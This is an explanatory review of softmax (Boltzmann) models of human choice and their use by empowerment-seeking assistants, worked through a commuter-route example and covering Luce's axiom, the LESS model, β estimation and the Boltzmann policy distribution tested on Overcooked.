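# Noise, habit or limited capacity: softmax models of human choice and what they tell an empowerment-seeking assistant

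## Softmax choice, information and empowerment: the background

A person walks to work each morning by one of three routes. Route B is the best, and the person takes it on most days. Sometimes they take A, which is slightly worse, and rarely C, which is much worse. An AI assistant operates the gates on these routes and has to decide whether to leave all three open. It doesn't know what the person wants from any particular walk. It has only a record of past walks and a model of how people choose.

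Researchers who build robots and AI assistants often use a softmax rule as that model. Under this rule, the person is more likely to choose better options, but no choice is certain. The rule describes how often the person strays from B, but not why. They might simply make errors, such as missing a turning, or they might have a habit of taking A. Or working out which route is best today may not be worth the effort at eight in the morning. If the assistant aims to preserve what the person is able to do, does the cause of these lapses matter for the decision about the gates?

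### The softmax rule

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Examples are "always take route B" and "take route B unless it's raining, and otherwise toss a coin between A and C". The value of an action is the total reward a person can expect from taking it and continuing from there. Reward is a number for how good each step is to that person. For a single walk to work, the value of taking a route is just how good the route is to them.

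The commuter comes from Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, who use routes A, B and C to compare models of human behaviour. To put numbers on the example, let A be worth 4, B worth 5 and C worth 1. The softmax rule is then

probability of an action = exp(β × its value) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions.

Here exp is the exponential function and β, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly choice depends on value. The name comes from physics, where the same formula gives the probability that a system is in a state with a given energy, and β falls as the temperature rises. At β = 1 the exponentials are about 54.6 for A, 148.4 for B and 2.7 for C. They add up to 205.7, so the person takes A about 27% of the time, B 72% and C 1%. Later examples use the same three routes and values.

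| β | Route A (worth 4) | Route B (worth 5) | Route C (worth 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 57% | 8% |
| 1 | 27% | 72% | 1% |
| 3 | 5% | 95% | under 0.001% |

At β = 0, value has no influence on the choice. As β grows without limit, the probability that the person takes route B approaches 1. The probability of taking route A rises slightly at first, because A gains more probability from C than it loses to B.

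For a given β, the odds between two routes depend only on the difference in their values. At β = 1, the odds of B over A are about 2.7 to 1 because B is worth one point more, and they would be the same if every route were worth ten points more or if C did not exist. Doubling all the values has the same effect as doubling β, so a figure for β means little unless the units of value are specified.

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls softmax the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from reward. Researchers use it in exploration methods, in the preference models used to train chatbots, and to infer people's rewards from their behaviour. Economists, psychologists and information theorists have derived the same formula from different assumptions, so rival accounts of human error share it.

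### Measuring information

Suppose a person sits at a panel with two buttons. The red button lights a red lamp and the green button lights a green one. The person presses red nine times in ten.

Entropy is the average uncertainty about an outcome, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. It is calculated by multiplying each probability by the base-2 logarithm of its inverse and adding the results. If the person pressed the two buttons equally often, the entropy of their presses would be 1 bit. It is only 0.47 bits because an onlooker who always guesses red will usually be right.

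Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. *A space of goals* (2021), a paper on agents with limited information, explains it as the additional information that a message needs when its sender assumes the wrong probabilities. An onlooker who expected an even mix of red and green would need 0.53 extra bits per press to record this person's choices. The measure depends on direction, so it isn't a true distance. Someone who expected nine reds in ten and met an even mix would need 0.74 extra bits per press.

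Mutual information is how much you learn about one variable by knowing another, measured in bits. If the wiring works, anyone who sees the lamp knows which button the person pressed, so the lamp carries all 0.47 bits of information about the press.

Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any pattern of button-pressing could produce. For this panel it is 1 bit, which a person would reach by pressing red and green equally often. If a wiring fault made one press in ten light the wrong lamp, the capacity would fall to 0.53 bits, and if somebody cut the wires, it would fall to zero. Mutual information depends on both the wiring and the person's fondness for red, while capacity depends only on the wiring.

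### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, turned channel capacity into a measure of control. They define an agent's empowerment as the capacity of the channel from its actions to its own later sensor readings:

empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing the next n actions, of the mutual information between those actions and the sensor reading n steps later.

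Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) describe empowerment as a measure of both an agent's control and its ability to sense that control. The definition includes a sensor because an agent can have control without knowing it. For example, a neurosurgeon might notice that you can make a particular neuron in your brain fire, but you will never know this if you never perceive the result. Work on assistants mostly replaces the sensor reading with the later state of the world.

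A companion paper from the same year, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, illustrates the measure with simple examples. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same perceived result has no empowerment, while an agent that can reliably bring about either of two distinguishable states has 1 bit. When the result of each action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes within reach. On an open grid, an agent that can stand still or move in one of four directions at each step has 2.3 bits of empowerment over one step and 5.9 bits over five. A fixed box nearby lowers the figure because it blocks some paths. A box that the agent can push raises it, to as much as 7.8 bits over five steps, because the agent can also decide where the box ends up. Klyubin and colleagues therefore advise, "everything else being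 equal, keep your options open."

The commuter's empowerment depends on what counts as a different outcome. If the only outcome that counts is whether they are at their desk by nine, and every route gets them there, the choice of route gives them no empowerment. If the street they walk along also counts, the choice gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. To reach that figure they would have to use A, B and C equally often, which nobody who cared about the walk would do. With the softmax probabilities at β = 1, the choice of route carries 0.93 bits. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) call this kind of quantity effective empowerment in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*.

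The measure appeals to designers of assistants because computing it requires no knowledge of what the person wants. The usual alternative, inferring the goal from behaviour, can go wrong. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) give the example of a robot that operates four doors, A to D, for a person who wants to get to C. A robot that infers goals may choose B by mistake, while one guided by empowerment opens both B and C. Opening the other two would not give the person any more options, since A is too small for them and D leads to the same place as C.

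Du and colleagues also compared the two approaches in a grid world, where blocks surrounded a simulated person on all four sides and only the assistant could move them. When the goal-inferring assistant had two candidate goals, one of them correct, it succeeded every time, and the person needed 2.6 steps on average. When neither candidate was the true goal, its success rate dropped to 55%. In the failures, it moved a block onto the square the person was trying to reach. The empowerment-maximising assistant succeeded every time, but the person needed 4.8 steps on average. So inference is the better method when the possible goals are few and known, and empowerment is useful when they aren't.

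Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, think the second situation is the normal one, because people's goals change and often can't be identified from their behaviour. They keep the goal-agnostic aim but replace channel capacity with a measure of how many possible goals a person would actually attain, which this report calls goal-attainment power.

Researchers have also applied the idea outside grid worlds. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained language models as coding assistants that write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. In a study with 18 participants, people preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time. The study was small and covered only one kind of work, but it shows that the aim of empowering people can shape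 a product they might use.

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) found that assistants serving one user reduced a bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of their test environments, depending on the conditions. The commuter walks alone, so this problem doesn't arise here.

### From goal to action, and from action to world

This picture contains two channels that are easy to confuse. The first runs from the person's goal to their action, and it carries a lot of information when the person acts differently depending on what they want. The second runs from the action to the world, and it carries a lot of information when different actions have different effects.

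If the person at the panel wants red light on half of all evenings and green light on the other half, always pressing the matching button sends 1 bit from goal to action and 1 bit from action to lamp. If the person tosses a coin to choose the button instead, no information passes from goal to action, and an onlooker who sees only the presses can't guess the goal better than chance, as Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) note in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*. The presses still determine which lamp comes on, so 1 bit still passes from action to lamp. With the wires cut, a person who always presses the matching button still sends 1 bit from goal to action, but the presses no longer affect the lamps.

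Empowerment measures only the channel from actions to the world. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) stress in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that the pattern of actions that achieves the maximum serves only to score a person's situation, not to model what the person will do. They use the term "goal-blind influence" for effects on the world that come from randomness in a person's pursuit of a goal, and the coin-tosser has plenty of this influence.

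The inverse temperature β, by contrast, is a property of the goal-to-action channel. If the light that the person wants is worth one point more than the other, a softmax chooser at β = 1 presses the correct button 73% of the time, and the presses carry 0.16 bits about the goal. At β = 3 the person presses the correct button 95% of the time, and the presses carry 0.72 bits. The capacity of the panel is 1 bit in both cases. It would still be 1 bit if somebody crossed the wires so that each button lit the other's light, although a person who hadn't noticed would get the wrong light whenever they pressed the button they meant to.

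A large capacity can even be useless. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case in which a person has one of four possible goals and a robot can enable either of two sets of controls. One set is a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals, which offers 9 bits of capacity over three steps. The other set leads straight to the goals and offers 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises empowerment will choose the switches and leave the person unable to reach any of the goals.

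The case is contrived, but the gap also appears in random environments. In 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, where every outcome was a possible goal, the state with the highest empowerment was also the state where outcomes revealed most about the person's goal only 58% of the time.

Surroundings can shape an action as well as goals. A commuter, for example, may respond to rain or a crowded bridge. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) use "plasticity" to mean an agent's capacity to be influenced by its observations, and treat it as the counterpart of empowerment. *A space of goals* interprets the mutual information between situation and action more practically, as the amount of information an agent must take in from its surroundings to select an action. Taking in this information may require effort, and one account of human lapses starts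 from that assumption.

### Three accounts of the lapses

Three accounts can each give the same probabilities of 27%, 72% and 1% for a single morning's walk. According to Boltzmann rationality, the person is trying to take the best route, and each departure from it is a random error, independent of earlier ones. The Boltzmann policy distribution (BPD), which Laidlaw and Dragan proposed, applies the softmax rule to whole policies instead of single choices, so a person with a slightly bad policy keeps departing from the best route in the same way. In an information-cost model, the person trades the value of a choice against the information processing needed to make it, and lapses remain where the gain from avoiding them is too small to justify the extra processing.

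## The first view: people maximise reward with random error

Softmax makes a mistake less likely the more reward it loses, and a single number, β, sets the overall rate of mistakes. The simplest model of independent random errors would instead have the commuter pick a route at random one morning in ten and take B on the rest. The commuter would then mistakenly take C, a much worse route, as often as A, but people seldom confuse options that differ so much in value. Several derivations that start from quite different assumptions also lead to softmax.

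### Luce's axiom

In 1959 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever other options are available. This property is now known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. For example, the commuter's odds of choosing B over A did not depend on C.

Heckman (2023), in *Conditional Logit Models*, derives a formula from this in a few lines. Assume that every option has some chance of being chosen, and take one of them, say C, as a benchmark. Let v(A) be the odds of A over C when those are the only two routes, and v(B) the odds of B over C. By the axiom, these odds hold on every larger menu too, so the probabilities of A, B and C must stand in the ratio v(A) : v(B) : 1. Since they also add up to 1,

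probability of an option = its v ÷ the sum of v over all options on the menu.

This is Luce's rule, and v can still be any positive number. To get softmax, v has to be the exponential of β times the option's value. Many users assume this, but Pitis gives an argument for it. Suppose the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their values. If B is one point better than A, and A is three points better than C, then B is four points better than C. Under Luce's rule, the odds of B over C equal the odds of B over A multiplied by the odds of A over C. If f(d) is the odds for a difference of d points, then f(1) × f(3) = f(4), and in general f(x) × f(y) = f(x + y). The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, f(d) = exp(βd). A rule such as "the odds are one plus the difference" fails because it gives f(1) = 2, f(3) = 4 and f(4) = 5, but 2 × 4 = 8. The argument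 needs at least three options, because with two any increasing function works.

According to Decision Science News, Luce offered the axiom as a simple theory with testable consequences, not as the correct account of choice. He deliberately left out the similarity between options, which matters a good deal for robots.

### Errors in perceived value

In an older line of work, the randomness is in how good the options seem. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone suggested that a person draws new scores for the options at each choice and picks the option with the highest score. For the commuter, each route's score on a given morning is its usual value plus an error. *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) traces how economists adopted this random utility model.

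The choice probabilities depend on how the errors are distributed. Thurstone used the bell curve for the errors. Softmax results if the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve that statisticians use for extremes such as the highest flood of the year. The chance that an error is below x is exp(−exp(−βx)), and the standard deviation of the errors is about 1.28 ÷ β. At β = 1, a typical error is slightly larger than the one-point gap between A and B.

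Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* derives softmax from Gumbel errors using two properties of the Gumbel curve. First, the highest of several Gumbel scores is itself a Gumbel score, with its peak at (1/β) × ln(the sum of exp(β × value)). B can therefore be compared with a single rival, "the better of A and C", instead of with each separately. At β = 1 this rival has its peak at ln(e⁴ + e¹), or about 4.05. Second, the difference between two independent Gumbel scores follows a logistic curve, so B beats the rival with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × gap)). The gap is 0.95 points, which gives 72%, the same figure that softmax gave for B.

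Conversely, McFadden reports that if the errors are independent and follow the same distribution, only the Gumbel (which he calls Weibull) produces Luce's rule. There is no obvious reason why the commuter's errors each morning would follow a Gumbel curve rather than a bell curve, so the derivation seems more useful for showing what softmax assumes than as evidence that people meet the assumption.

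McFadden also points out that a person who draws fresh scores for every choice is formally equivalent to a crowd of people with different but fixed tastes, each of whom chooses once. Economists like this equivalence because everybody in the crowd is perfectly rational. The equivalence should make an assistant at the gates cautious, because a member of the crowd who walks along A likes A best, and closing A would take away the route they wanted. Boltzmann rationality adds the claim that the variation in the scores is error, which the formula alone does not support.

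### Settling for good enough

Another derivation starts from how well the person does overall, without using the scores. Herbert Simon, who introduced the idea of bounded rationality, argued that people "satisfice", meaning they stop looking once they find an option that is good enough. Suppose we know only that the commuter's walks are worth 4.68 on average, while always taking B would be worth 5. Many patterns of choice have that average, such as taking B on 92% of days and C on the other 8%, or B on 68% and A on 32%.

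The principle of maximum entropy is to choose, among such patterns, the most uncertain one that fits what is known, so as not to assume more than one knows. The first pattern has an entropy of 0.40 bits and the second 0.90. The highest entropy among the patterns that fit is 0.93 bits, and the pattern that reaches it is softmax with β = 1. Softmax has the highest entropy for any set of options and any shortfall between zero and that of choosing at random. Each shortfall corresponds to exactly one β. For example, β = 3 describes a commuter who loses 0.05 points a day, and β = 0.5 describes one who loses 0.66.

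This is probably the best defence of softmax for a designer who knows little about the person, but it depends on that ignorance. If the designer also knew that this commuter tends to repeat Monday's mistake on Tuesday, the same principle would lead to a different distribution. Pitis also lists a 2013 account of bounded rationality by Ortega and Braun, who reach the same formula by minimising a quantity modelled on free energy in thermodynamics. That quantity includes a penalty on information, which the third view takes literally.

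### From single choices to whole trajectories

Robots mostly watch people do things that take many steps. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out, from such behaviour, which reward the person is pursuing. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, recount that early methods assumed perfect demonstrators, and that several groups with different motivations then converged on the Boltzmann model. One of these was Ziebart and colleagues (2008), whose method is known as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. It applies the maximum-entropy principle to trajectories, meaning whole sequences of states and actions. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, states the problem as finding the most uncertain distribution over trajectories whose average cost is close to the lowest possible. With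 β added to set how close, the solution is

probability of a trajectory ∝ exp(β × total reward along the trajectory),

where ∝ means "is proportional to".

The formula assigns probabilities to whole trajectories, yet it makes each action independent of earlier ones once the present state is known. Suppose the commuter has reached a bridge and can turn left or right. A trajectory's total reward is the reward so far plus the reward still to come, and the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. All trajectories that share the walk up to the bridge have the same factor for that part, which cancels when we calculate the odds of left against right. The odds therefore don't depend on how the commuter got to the bridge. This requires that rewards add up step by step and that the state contains everything relevant to later rewards.

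When the world is unpredictable, nobody can choose a whole trajectory in advance, so Ghosal and colleagues apply softmax at each step and multiply the resulting probabilities. In their version, an action's value includes a bonus for the randomness of later choices, but the actions are again independent given the states.

This independence is a strong assumption. With the usual values and β = 1, the chance that the commuter takes A ten mornings in a row is about 1 in 580,000. An assistant that saw this would have to conclude that the commuter prefers A, because the model doesn't allow for a person who prefers B but keeps making the same mistake. Laidlaw and Dragan found that the model predicted people's play in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked poorly, and their alternative drops the independence assumption.

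### Working backwards from behaviour

The independence also makes the model easy to use, because an assistant can update its odds with one multiplication or division per observed choice. Suppose the assistant is sure that C is the worst route but doesn't know whether the commuter values A at 4 and B at 5 or the other way round, and it starts at even odds. At β = 1, each walk along B multiplies the odds in favour of B by 2.7, and each walk along A divides them by the same amount. After three walks along B and one along A, the odds are 7.4 to 1, so the assistant is 88% sure that the commuter prefers B.

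A model of a perfectly rational commuter could not have explained the same data. A perfect chooser always takes the better option, so a record that contains both A and B is impossible whichever is better. Softmax gives every action some probability, so a single mistake can't rule out the correct hypothesis.

Ghosal and colleagues use the same formula for other kinds of evidence. If a person compares two trajectories that a robot shows them, the menu is those two. If the person presses a stop button, the menu is all the moments at which they could have pressed it. This lets a robot combine several kinds of feedback in one calculation and choose which kind to ask for next.

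### Near-duplicates and the LESS model

McFadden illustrates the weakness of Luce's axiom with a choice between a bicycle and a pony. Suppose buyers split evenly between them, and the shop then adds a second bicycle that differs only in colour and trim. Half the buyers should still want the pony, but under Luce's rule its share falls to a third if all three options are equally good.

The same thing happens on the way to work. Suppose the street along route B has two pavements, and the assistant lists each as a separate route worth 5. At β = 1, the probability of taking B rises from 72% to 84% and that of A falls from 27% to 15%, although only the assistant's list has changed. Economists deal with this by grouping similar options into "nests" and assuming that a person first picks a nest and then an option within it. That works for buses and bicycles, but the paths of a robot arm form a continuum,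 with no obvious place to draw the boundaries between nests.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, replace the nests with a graded measure of similarity. In their model, LESS (short for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections"),

probability of a trajectory ∝ exp(its reward) ÷ its total similarity to all available trajectories.

The similarity of two trajectories falls off along a bell curve as their features, such as length or distance from an obstacle, move apart. A trajectory with many close neighbours has a large divisor, so a cluster of near-copies together gets roughly the probability that one of them would have had alone. If the two pavements count as identical, each gets half of B's original weight, and the commuter's probabilities return to 72% and 27%. This violates Luce's axiom, because a new option now takes more probability from similar options than from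 different ones.

To test the model, Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 people online and excluded three who failed an attention check. In the control version, participants chose between equally short paths to the left and right of an obstacle, and 47.5% went left. Other participants saw the same map with two more equally short paths on the right. From the control result, the Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of this group would go left, and LESS predicted that 47.5% still would. Of the 37 people in the group, 15 (41%) went left, which differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS one.

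The second half of that result is weak evidence because the study had only 37 participants. The observed figure lies between the two predictions, so the extra paths may have drawn a few people to the right. Participants also tended to favour one of the three right-hand paths, which neither model predicted. But the study still shows a large error in the standard model on almost the simplest possible menu.

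Near-duplicates also distort what a robot learns. A demonstration in a crowded region of the trajectory space has many good alternatives, so the Boltzmann model gives it a low probability. A robot using this model learns too little from such demonstrations and too much from those in sparse regions. In simulations with 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model, inference was more accurate when the robot assumed the model that had generated the data. LESS is therefore an improvement only if people treat similar paths as one option.

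A study with a real robot arm had mixed results. Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a coffee mug, for instance to keep it away from a laptop. A program can't list every path an arm might take, so it has to sample some, and its conclusions can depend on the sample. On the laptop task, with a single demonstration, LESS gave more consistent conclusions than the Boltzmann model when the sample contained 10, 30 or 100 paths, and the two were equally consistent at 300 and 1,000. When the researchers pooled all twelve demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. They attributed this to the Boltzmann model relying heavily on a few demonstrations in sparse regions, which makes its conclusions consistent but not necessarily correct.

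### How much error to assume

Earlier researchers had mostly set β to 1 or another fixed number. Ghosal and colleagues kept the Boltzmann formula but asked what β should be. They compared the fixed default with a β fitted to the person, in simulated grid worlds where the reward depended on the colours of the squares. To fit β, they gave the simulated person four known reward functions, collected five pieces of feedback on each, and chose the β that made this feedback most probable. The robot then used that β to infer an unknown reward from five new pieces of feedback. When the simulated person was very error-prone, the fitted β led to much better inferences than the default and did about as well as the true β.

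Overestimating β did far more damage than underestimating it. Suppose the commuter prefers B but takes A by mistake, and the assistant with two hypotheses about A and B sees only that walk. If it assumes β = 1, it becomes 73% sure that the commuter prefers A. At β = 3 it is 95% sure, and at β = 10 it is almost certain. Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls at least exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person never errs, the true reward remains a best-fitting explanation at any β, and a low value only makes the robot slower to become confident. They advise designers who can't measure β to guess low.

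In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a method that infers rewards from demonstrations worked best with little data when it assumed a β below the demonstrator's true value. With more demonstrations, the true value mattered more.

People also make errors that lean in one direction, and Ghosal and colleagues simulated three such biases. Fitting β helped when the person was short-sighted or fixated on the most intense moments of an experience, but not when the person overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Even where it helped, the robot often did much worse than one that knew the exact bias. A low β can keep a robot from relying too much on biased behaviour, but it doesn't indicate which way the behaviour leans.

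The user study had only seven participants, who gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls and also compared pairs of trajectories. The fitted β improved inference from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered nearly perfectly. It helped most when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request. The method is hard to calibrate in practice because it assumes that a person can pursue a reward someone else has assigned them.

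A single β may also be too simple if someone chooses well in some situations and badly in others. Lerner proposes a β that varies with the state. The idea is plausible, but the only evidence so far comes from one toy grid world, where the method recovered known parameters. Lerner did not run the planned experiments with human data.

### The model in current use

The basic model remains standard. Companies that train chatbots on human feedback ask people which of two answers is better and fit a reward function to the results, usually with a fixed β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) objects that people's judgements have systematic biases. If three out of four people fall for a fallacy, fitting a model with β = 1 gives the fallacious answer a reward 1.1 points higher (the natural logarithm of 3), and more data from the same population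 only makes that estimate more precise.

Their remedy is to give each comparison its own β. A language model estimates the probability that the person's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and β falls towards 0 as that probability rises, so comparisons that are probably biased have little influence. In tests on data where biased choices outnumbered unbiased ones three to one, the resulting chatbots preferred the unbiased answer more often than chatbots trained in the usual way. The choice model is still softmax, but the information about which errors to expect now comes from outside it.

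In robotics, *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes the Boltzmann model as widely used when a person and a robot share control. Its reward is progress towards the goal minus a penalty for physical effort, so a lazy joystick movement need not be an error. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) uses one softmax for the person's choice of plan and another for slips in carrying it out. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) applies softmax to a person's estimate of the reward. That estimate approaches the true reward over time, so the model can describe someone who improves, which a fixed β alone cannot do.

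The model is also used in work on assistants that aim to empower people. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses nested Boltzmann models, in which the person and the robot each reason about how the other will interpret an action. In some tasks several actions serve the person's goal equally well, and this reasoning lets the person pick the one that also reveals the goal. Heitzig and Potham suggest that their own assistant model the person as following a habitual default policy, shaped by social norms, with some probability and otherwise choosing by softmax. The habitual part partly departs from the first view, since a habit can produce the same lapse every morning and independent errors almost never do.

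## The second view: people follow stable but imperfect policies

Laidlaw and Dragan built their model to allow for such habits. In their example, the commuter takes route A four days running, although B is worth a point more. For the fifth day, Boltzmann rationality still predicts B, with a probability of 72%, because under that model each day's error is independent of earlier ones. The Boltzmann policy distribution (BPD) predicts A, with a probability of 73%. Both predictions take the values of 4, 5 and 1 as known, which rules out the explanation that the commuter likes A best.

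### A softmax over policies

Boltzmann rationality applies softmax to trajectories, and the BPD applies it to policies:

probability of a policy π ∝ exp(β × J(π)),

where J(π) is the total reward that someone following π can expect, with later rewards counting for less. For the commuter, J can simply be the average worth of one walk, since adding more days has the same effect as raising β. "Always take B" then has a J of 5, "toss a coin between A and B" has 4.5, and "always take A" has 4. If nothing else distinguishes these policies, at β = 1 the first is 1.6 times as probable as the coin toss and 2.7 times as probable as always taking A.

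The commuter acts as if they drew a policy once and have followed it ever since, instead of making a fresh error each morning. The policy may include random choices, so the commuter's behavior can vary, but the probabilities stay the same from day to day.

### From past actions to the next prediction

An observer doesn't know which policy the person drew, but can narrow it down by watching. Suppose the only candidates are a B habit and an A habit. A commuter with the B habit takes B on nine mornings in ten and A on the tenth, which gives J = 4.9. A commuter with the A habit does the reverse, which gives J = 4.1. At β = 1, the starting odds are exp(0.8), or about 2.2 to 1, in favour of the B habit. The B habit therefore has a probability of 69% and the A habit 31%, so the chance of seeing A on the first morning is 0.31 × 0.9 + 0.69 × 0.1, or 35%.

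Now the commuter takes A. This is nine times as likely under the A habit as under the B habit, so the odds move by a factor of nine and favour the A habit by 4 to 1. Averaging the two policies' predictions with these new weights gives a 74% chance of A on the second day. After four walks along A, the observer is practically certain of the A habit and puts the chance of A at 90%, the most that either candidate allows. In general,

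probability of the next action = the sum, over all policies, of (the policy's probability given the past actions) × (the probability that the policy gives to the action).

The full BPD covers every possible mixture of the three routes, so the sum becomes an integral, but the steps are the same. With β = 1 and no prior preference among the mixtures, the probability of A is 35% on the first day. It rises to 52% after one walk along A, 62% after two, 68% after three and 73% after four. These settings reproduce the figure in Laidlaw and Dragan's example.

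### How rigid the habits are

"No prior preference among the mixtures" is an assumption, because the BPD needs a base measure, which weights the policies before reward is considered. Laidlaw and Dragan use a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1, and apply it separately in each situation. Its density is proportional to the product of the action probabilities, each raised to the power α − 1. At α = 1, every mixture has equal weight. An α below 1 gives more weight to policies that nearly always take the same action in a given situation, and an α above 1 gives more weight to policies that spread their choices evenly.

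The effect on the commuter is large. All the figures below use β = 1.

| Model | Day 1: A / B / C | Day 2: A, after one walk along A | Day 5: A, after four walks along A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boltzmann rationality | 27% / 72% / 1% | 27% | 27% |
| BPD, α close to 0 | 27% / 72% / 1% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| BPD, α = 0.2 | 31% / 61% / 7% | 76% | 92% |
| BPD, α = 1 | 35% / 46% / 19% | 52% | 73% |

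When α is close to 0, every policy is a pure habit, and the BPD makes the same predictions as Boltzmann rationality for the first morning but completely different ones for the second. At higher values of α, the predictions differ even on the first morning, because many of the policies the BPD allows waste some walks on C. A designer who fits β under one model therefore can't use the same value in the other.

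Under the BPD, a person's action in one situation can help to predict their actions in others, even though the base measure treats situations as unrelated. The reward links them. Someone who starts round the left side of a pond gains nothing by it unless they keep left at the next bend, so the policies with high rewards are those whose choices fit together. An observer who sees the first turn can therefore better predict the second, even if they have never watched the person reach that bend.

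### Computing the distribution

The commuter's policy is three numbers that add up to 1. A policy for the cooking game Overcooked needs six numbers, one per action, for every arrangement of players, pots and ingredients. Nobody can consider such policies one by one, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximate the distribution over policies with neural networks.

Their policy network takes in the current situation and a latent vector, which is a list of random numbers (1,000 for Overcooked) drawn from bell curves. It returns a probability for each action. If the latent vector stays fixed while the situation changes, the network behaves as one complete policy, so each draw of the vector defines a simulated player with particular habits.

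Training should bring this population of players as close as possible to the BPD, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. Some algebra shows that this is the same as maximising

β × the players' average expected reward − the divergence of their policies from the base distribution.

The reward term pushes the players towards good play, and the divergence term stops them from all converging on the same perfect policy. An information-cost model has a similar trade-off within each decision.

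Ordinary reinforcement learning can handle the reward term. The divergence is too hard to calculate, so another network, the discriminator, estimates it. The discriminator takes ten situations, with the action taken in each, and learns to classify whether they came from the policy network or from a policy drawn from the base distribution. If a sample is three times as likely to come from the policy network, the ideal score is ln 3, or about 1.1. The divergence is the average of these scores over the policy network's players. With longer samples, the task became too easy for the discriminator and training became unstable.

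This procedure uses no human data if the designer knows the reward. The assistant uses human actions only when it meets a person and has to predict what they will do next. Laidlaw and Dragan tried two ways of making these predictions. One, mean-field variational inference, estimates the person's latent vector with a separate bell curve for each of its numbers, and updates the estimate after every action. It is slow, and it can't represent an either-or belief, such as "this player always goes left or always goes right".

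The alternative is to skip the estimate and predict actions directly. Laidlaw and Dragan drew 50,000 policies from the trained network, let each play one game, and trained a transformer (the type of network behind chatbots) to predict the next action from the game so far. Because each sampled player has consistent habits, the transformer learns to use a new player's first few actions to predict later ones.

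### Simulated apple pickers

The first experiment used a small grid world in which a person carries apples from a tree in one corner to a basket in the opposite corner, going around an obstacle on each trip. The network's latent vector had only two numbers. After training, one set the person's direction on the way to the tree and the other set the direction on the way back. The network learned this without being given the ways in which people might differ.

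Laidlaw and Dragan then simulated people who had a usual direction for each leg. A "consistency" setting controlled how often they took it, from 0.5 (a random direction each time) to 1 (always the usual one). The score was cross-entropy, the average of −ln(the probability the model gave to the action the person took), so lower is better. The BPD predicted the most consistent people especially well, as expected, since it was built for them.

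The BPD also beat Boltzmann rationality on simulated people with a consistency of 0.5, who had no preferred direction to learn. They still never turned back halfway, and the BPD learned this, while Boltzmann rationality kept assigning some probability to their turning back. This result is useful, but the experimenters wrote the habits into the simulation, so it shows only that the method can find habits where they exist.

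### Predicting real players in Overcooked

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the models on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players share a kitchen, put ingredients in pots, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it. The recordings came from an earlier study by Carroll and colleagues, and each lasted about 1,200 time steps, or three minutes. Laidlaw and Dragan used three kitchen layouts, called Cramped Room, Forced Coordination and Coordination Ring. At every step, the models had to predict a player's next action from the game so far. For comparison, the researchers also trained a model by behaviour cloning, which fits a network to recordings of what other people did in each situation.

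On all three layouts, Boltzmann rationality and a policy trained to play as well as possible with a copy of itself both predicted players' moves no better than random guessing. The BPD with the transformer came close to behaviour cloning, although it had seen no human play except the current game. Variational inference did less well. Laidlaw and Dragan also show a case from each layout in which a player reached the same situation several times and made the same poor move each time. The BPD learned to predict that move, while Boltzmann rationality kept predicting the better one.

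Boltzmann rationality is a better model of the players than this result suggests. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", where the player did nothing for that step, so a model can score well by predicting "stay" with high probability. When Laidlaw and Dragan removed these steps, Boltzmann rationality predicted better, though still not as well as the BPD or behaviour cloning. Part of the BPD's lead on the full data therefore probably comes from learning that people often stand still. They also set β to 10 for both models, the lowest value that still produced competent play, instead of fitting it to the players. A fitted β might have helped Boltzmann rationality a little.

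To test whether knowing the reward mattered, Laidlaw and Dragan also trained a transformer on policies drawn from the base distribution alone, regardless of how well they played. It predicted actions about as well as the BPD on the full data but poorly once the "stay" actions were removed, which suggests that the BPD's success depends on knowing the players' goal as well as on observing their actions. On the remaining steps, which are harder to predict, the BPD picked the right action slightly less often than behaviour cloning.

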